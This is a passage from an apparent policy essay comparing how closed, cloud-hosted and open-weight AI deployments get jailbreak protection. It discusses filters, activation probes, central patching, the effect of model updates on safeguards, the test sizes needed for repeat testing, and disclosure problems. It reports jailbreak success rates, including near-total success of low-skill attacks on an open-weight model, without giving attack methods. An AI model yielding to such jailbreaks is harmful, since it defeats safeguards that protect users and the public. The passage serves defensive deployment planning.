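| Timing of updates | Provider | Provider and cloud company | Deployer |
| Extra filters on text | Deployer can add them | Deployer can add them | Deployer can add them |
| Probes on the model's activations | Provider only | Provider or host | Deployer |
| Fix for a new jailbreak | Provider can apply it for everyone | Provider, sometimes after a delay | Deployer has to find and install it |
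| Sudden loss of the model | Possible | Possible | Not once the deployer has a copy |

Protection also depends on the model's settings, which are easy to control and to overlook. In Conley and Chang's test, turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. A company that buys a finished chatbot instead of building one may not know whether the vendor turned reasoning off to save money.

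Updates are harder to deal with. A deployer of a closed model can often choose a named version, but the name may not cover the safeguards around it. Claude Fable 5 kept its name after its suspension, although it came back with a different classifier, and Anthropic later loosened other safeguards. Test results from June therefore describe a different system from the one customers used in July. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* (2025) also warns that model updates can reduce safety by accident.

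A deployer can watch for this by running the same multi-turn tests at regular intervals. Each round needs about 140 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 15%, so small tests won't reveal much. The deployer should get the provider's permission first. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, even when the purpose is to report a weakness.

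Extra filters are most useful for harms that the provider doesn't cover. For example, the travel company could add one for refund fraud and choose its own cut-off, but it can't loosen the provider's filter. When Fable 5 started flagging more routine coding, a software company that objected could ask for an exemption, accept the extra flags or change models.

A deployer that uses a model through a cloud platform depends on that platform as well as the model's developer. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it. The platform can help if it supplies good filters of its own, but the deployer then has to find out which company covers which harms.

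An open-weight model gives the deployer the most control and the most work. The model changes only if the deployer changes it, so test results stay valid and no government order or pause can remove it overnight. But the deployer has to supply every external safeguard, and the refusals that the developer trained into the model can be very weak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

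In all three arrangements, buyers have trouble checking what protection they are getting. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, responds to the lack of an agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. The public rankings partly fill this gap, but they are based on tests of the provider's system, not the deployer's product.

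### The case for central control

Depending on the provider also has a large advantage. A provider that learns of a jailbreak can update one classifier and protect every customer at once, including the many with no security staff. With an open-weight model, each operator has to install the fix, and attackers can keep using the old copy. The UK AI Security Institute lists this among the reasons open-weight models are so hard to defend. A company like the travel firm is unlikely to employ anyone who follows jailbreak research, so I expect it to gain more from central patching than it loses by giving up control.

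That advantage depends on the provider hearing about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing, and companies with an incentive to play down what researchers find. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should help if other providers do the same.

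Protection also depends on the provider acting. In the DeepSeek test, a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one, for anyone with access to the hosted service. DeepSeek could have patched it for all of those users but apparently hadn't. A provider's mistakes reach all of its customers as quickly as its fixes do, because a new jailbreak works against all of them until the provider patches it.

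Central patching protects the provider's customers more than it protects the public. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers who fail with one system will try others, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest capable models they can reach. A perfect patch for Claude doesn't stop someone who can break Grok for $58. However, the UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, and it put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Defenders can use those months to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak, but only if every company at the frontier protects its models well enough to create the delay.
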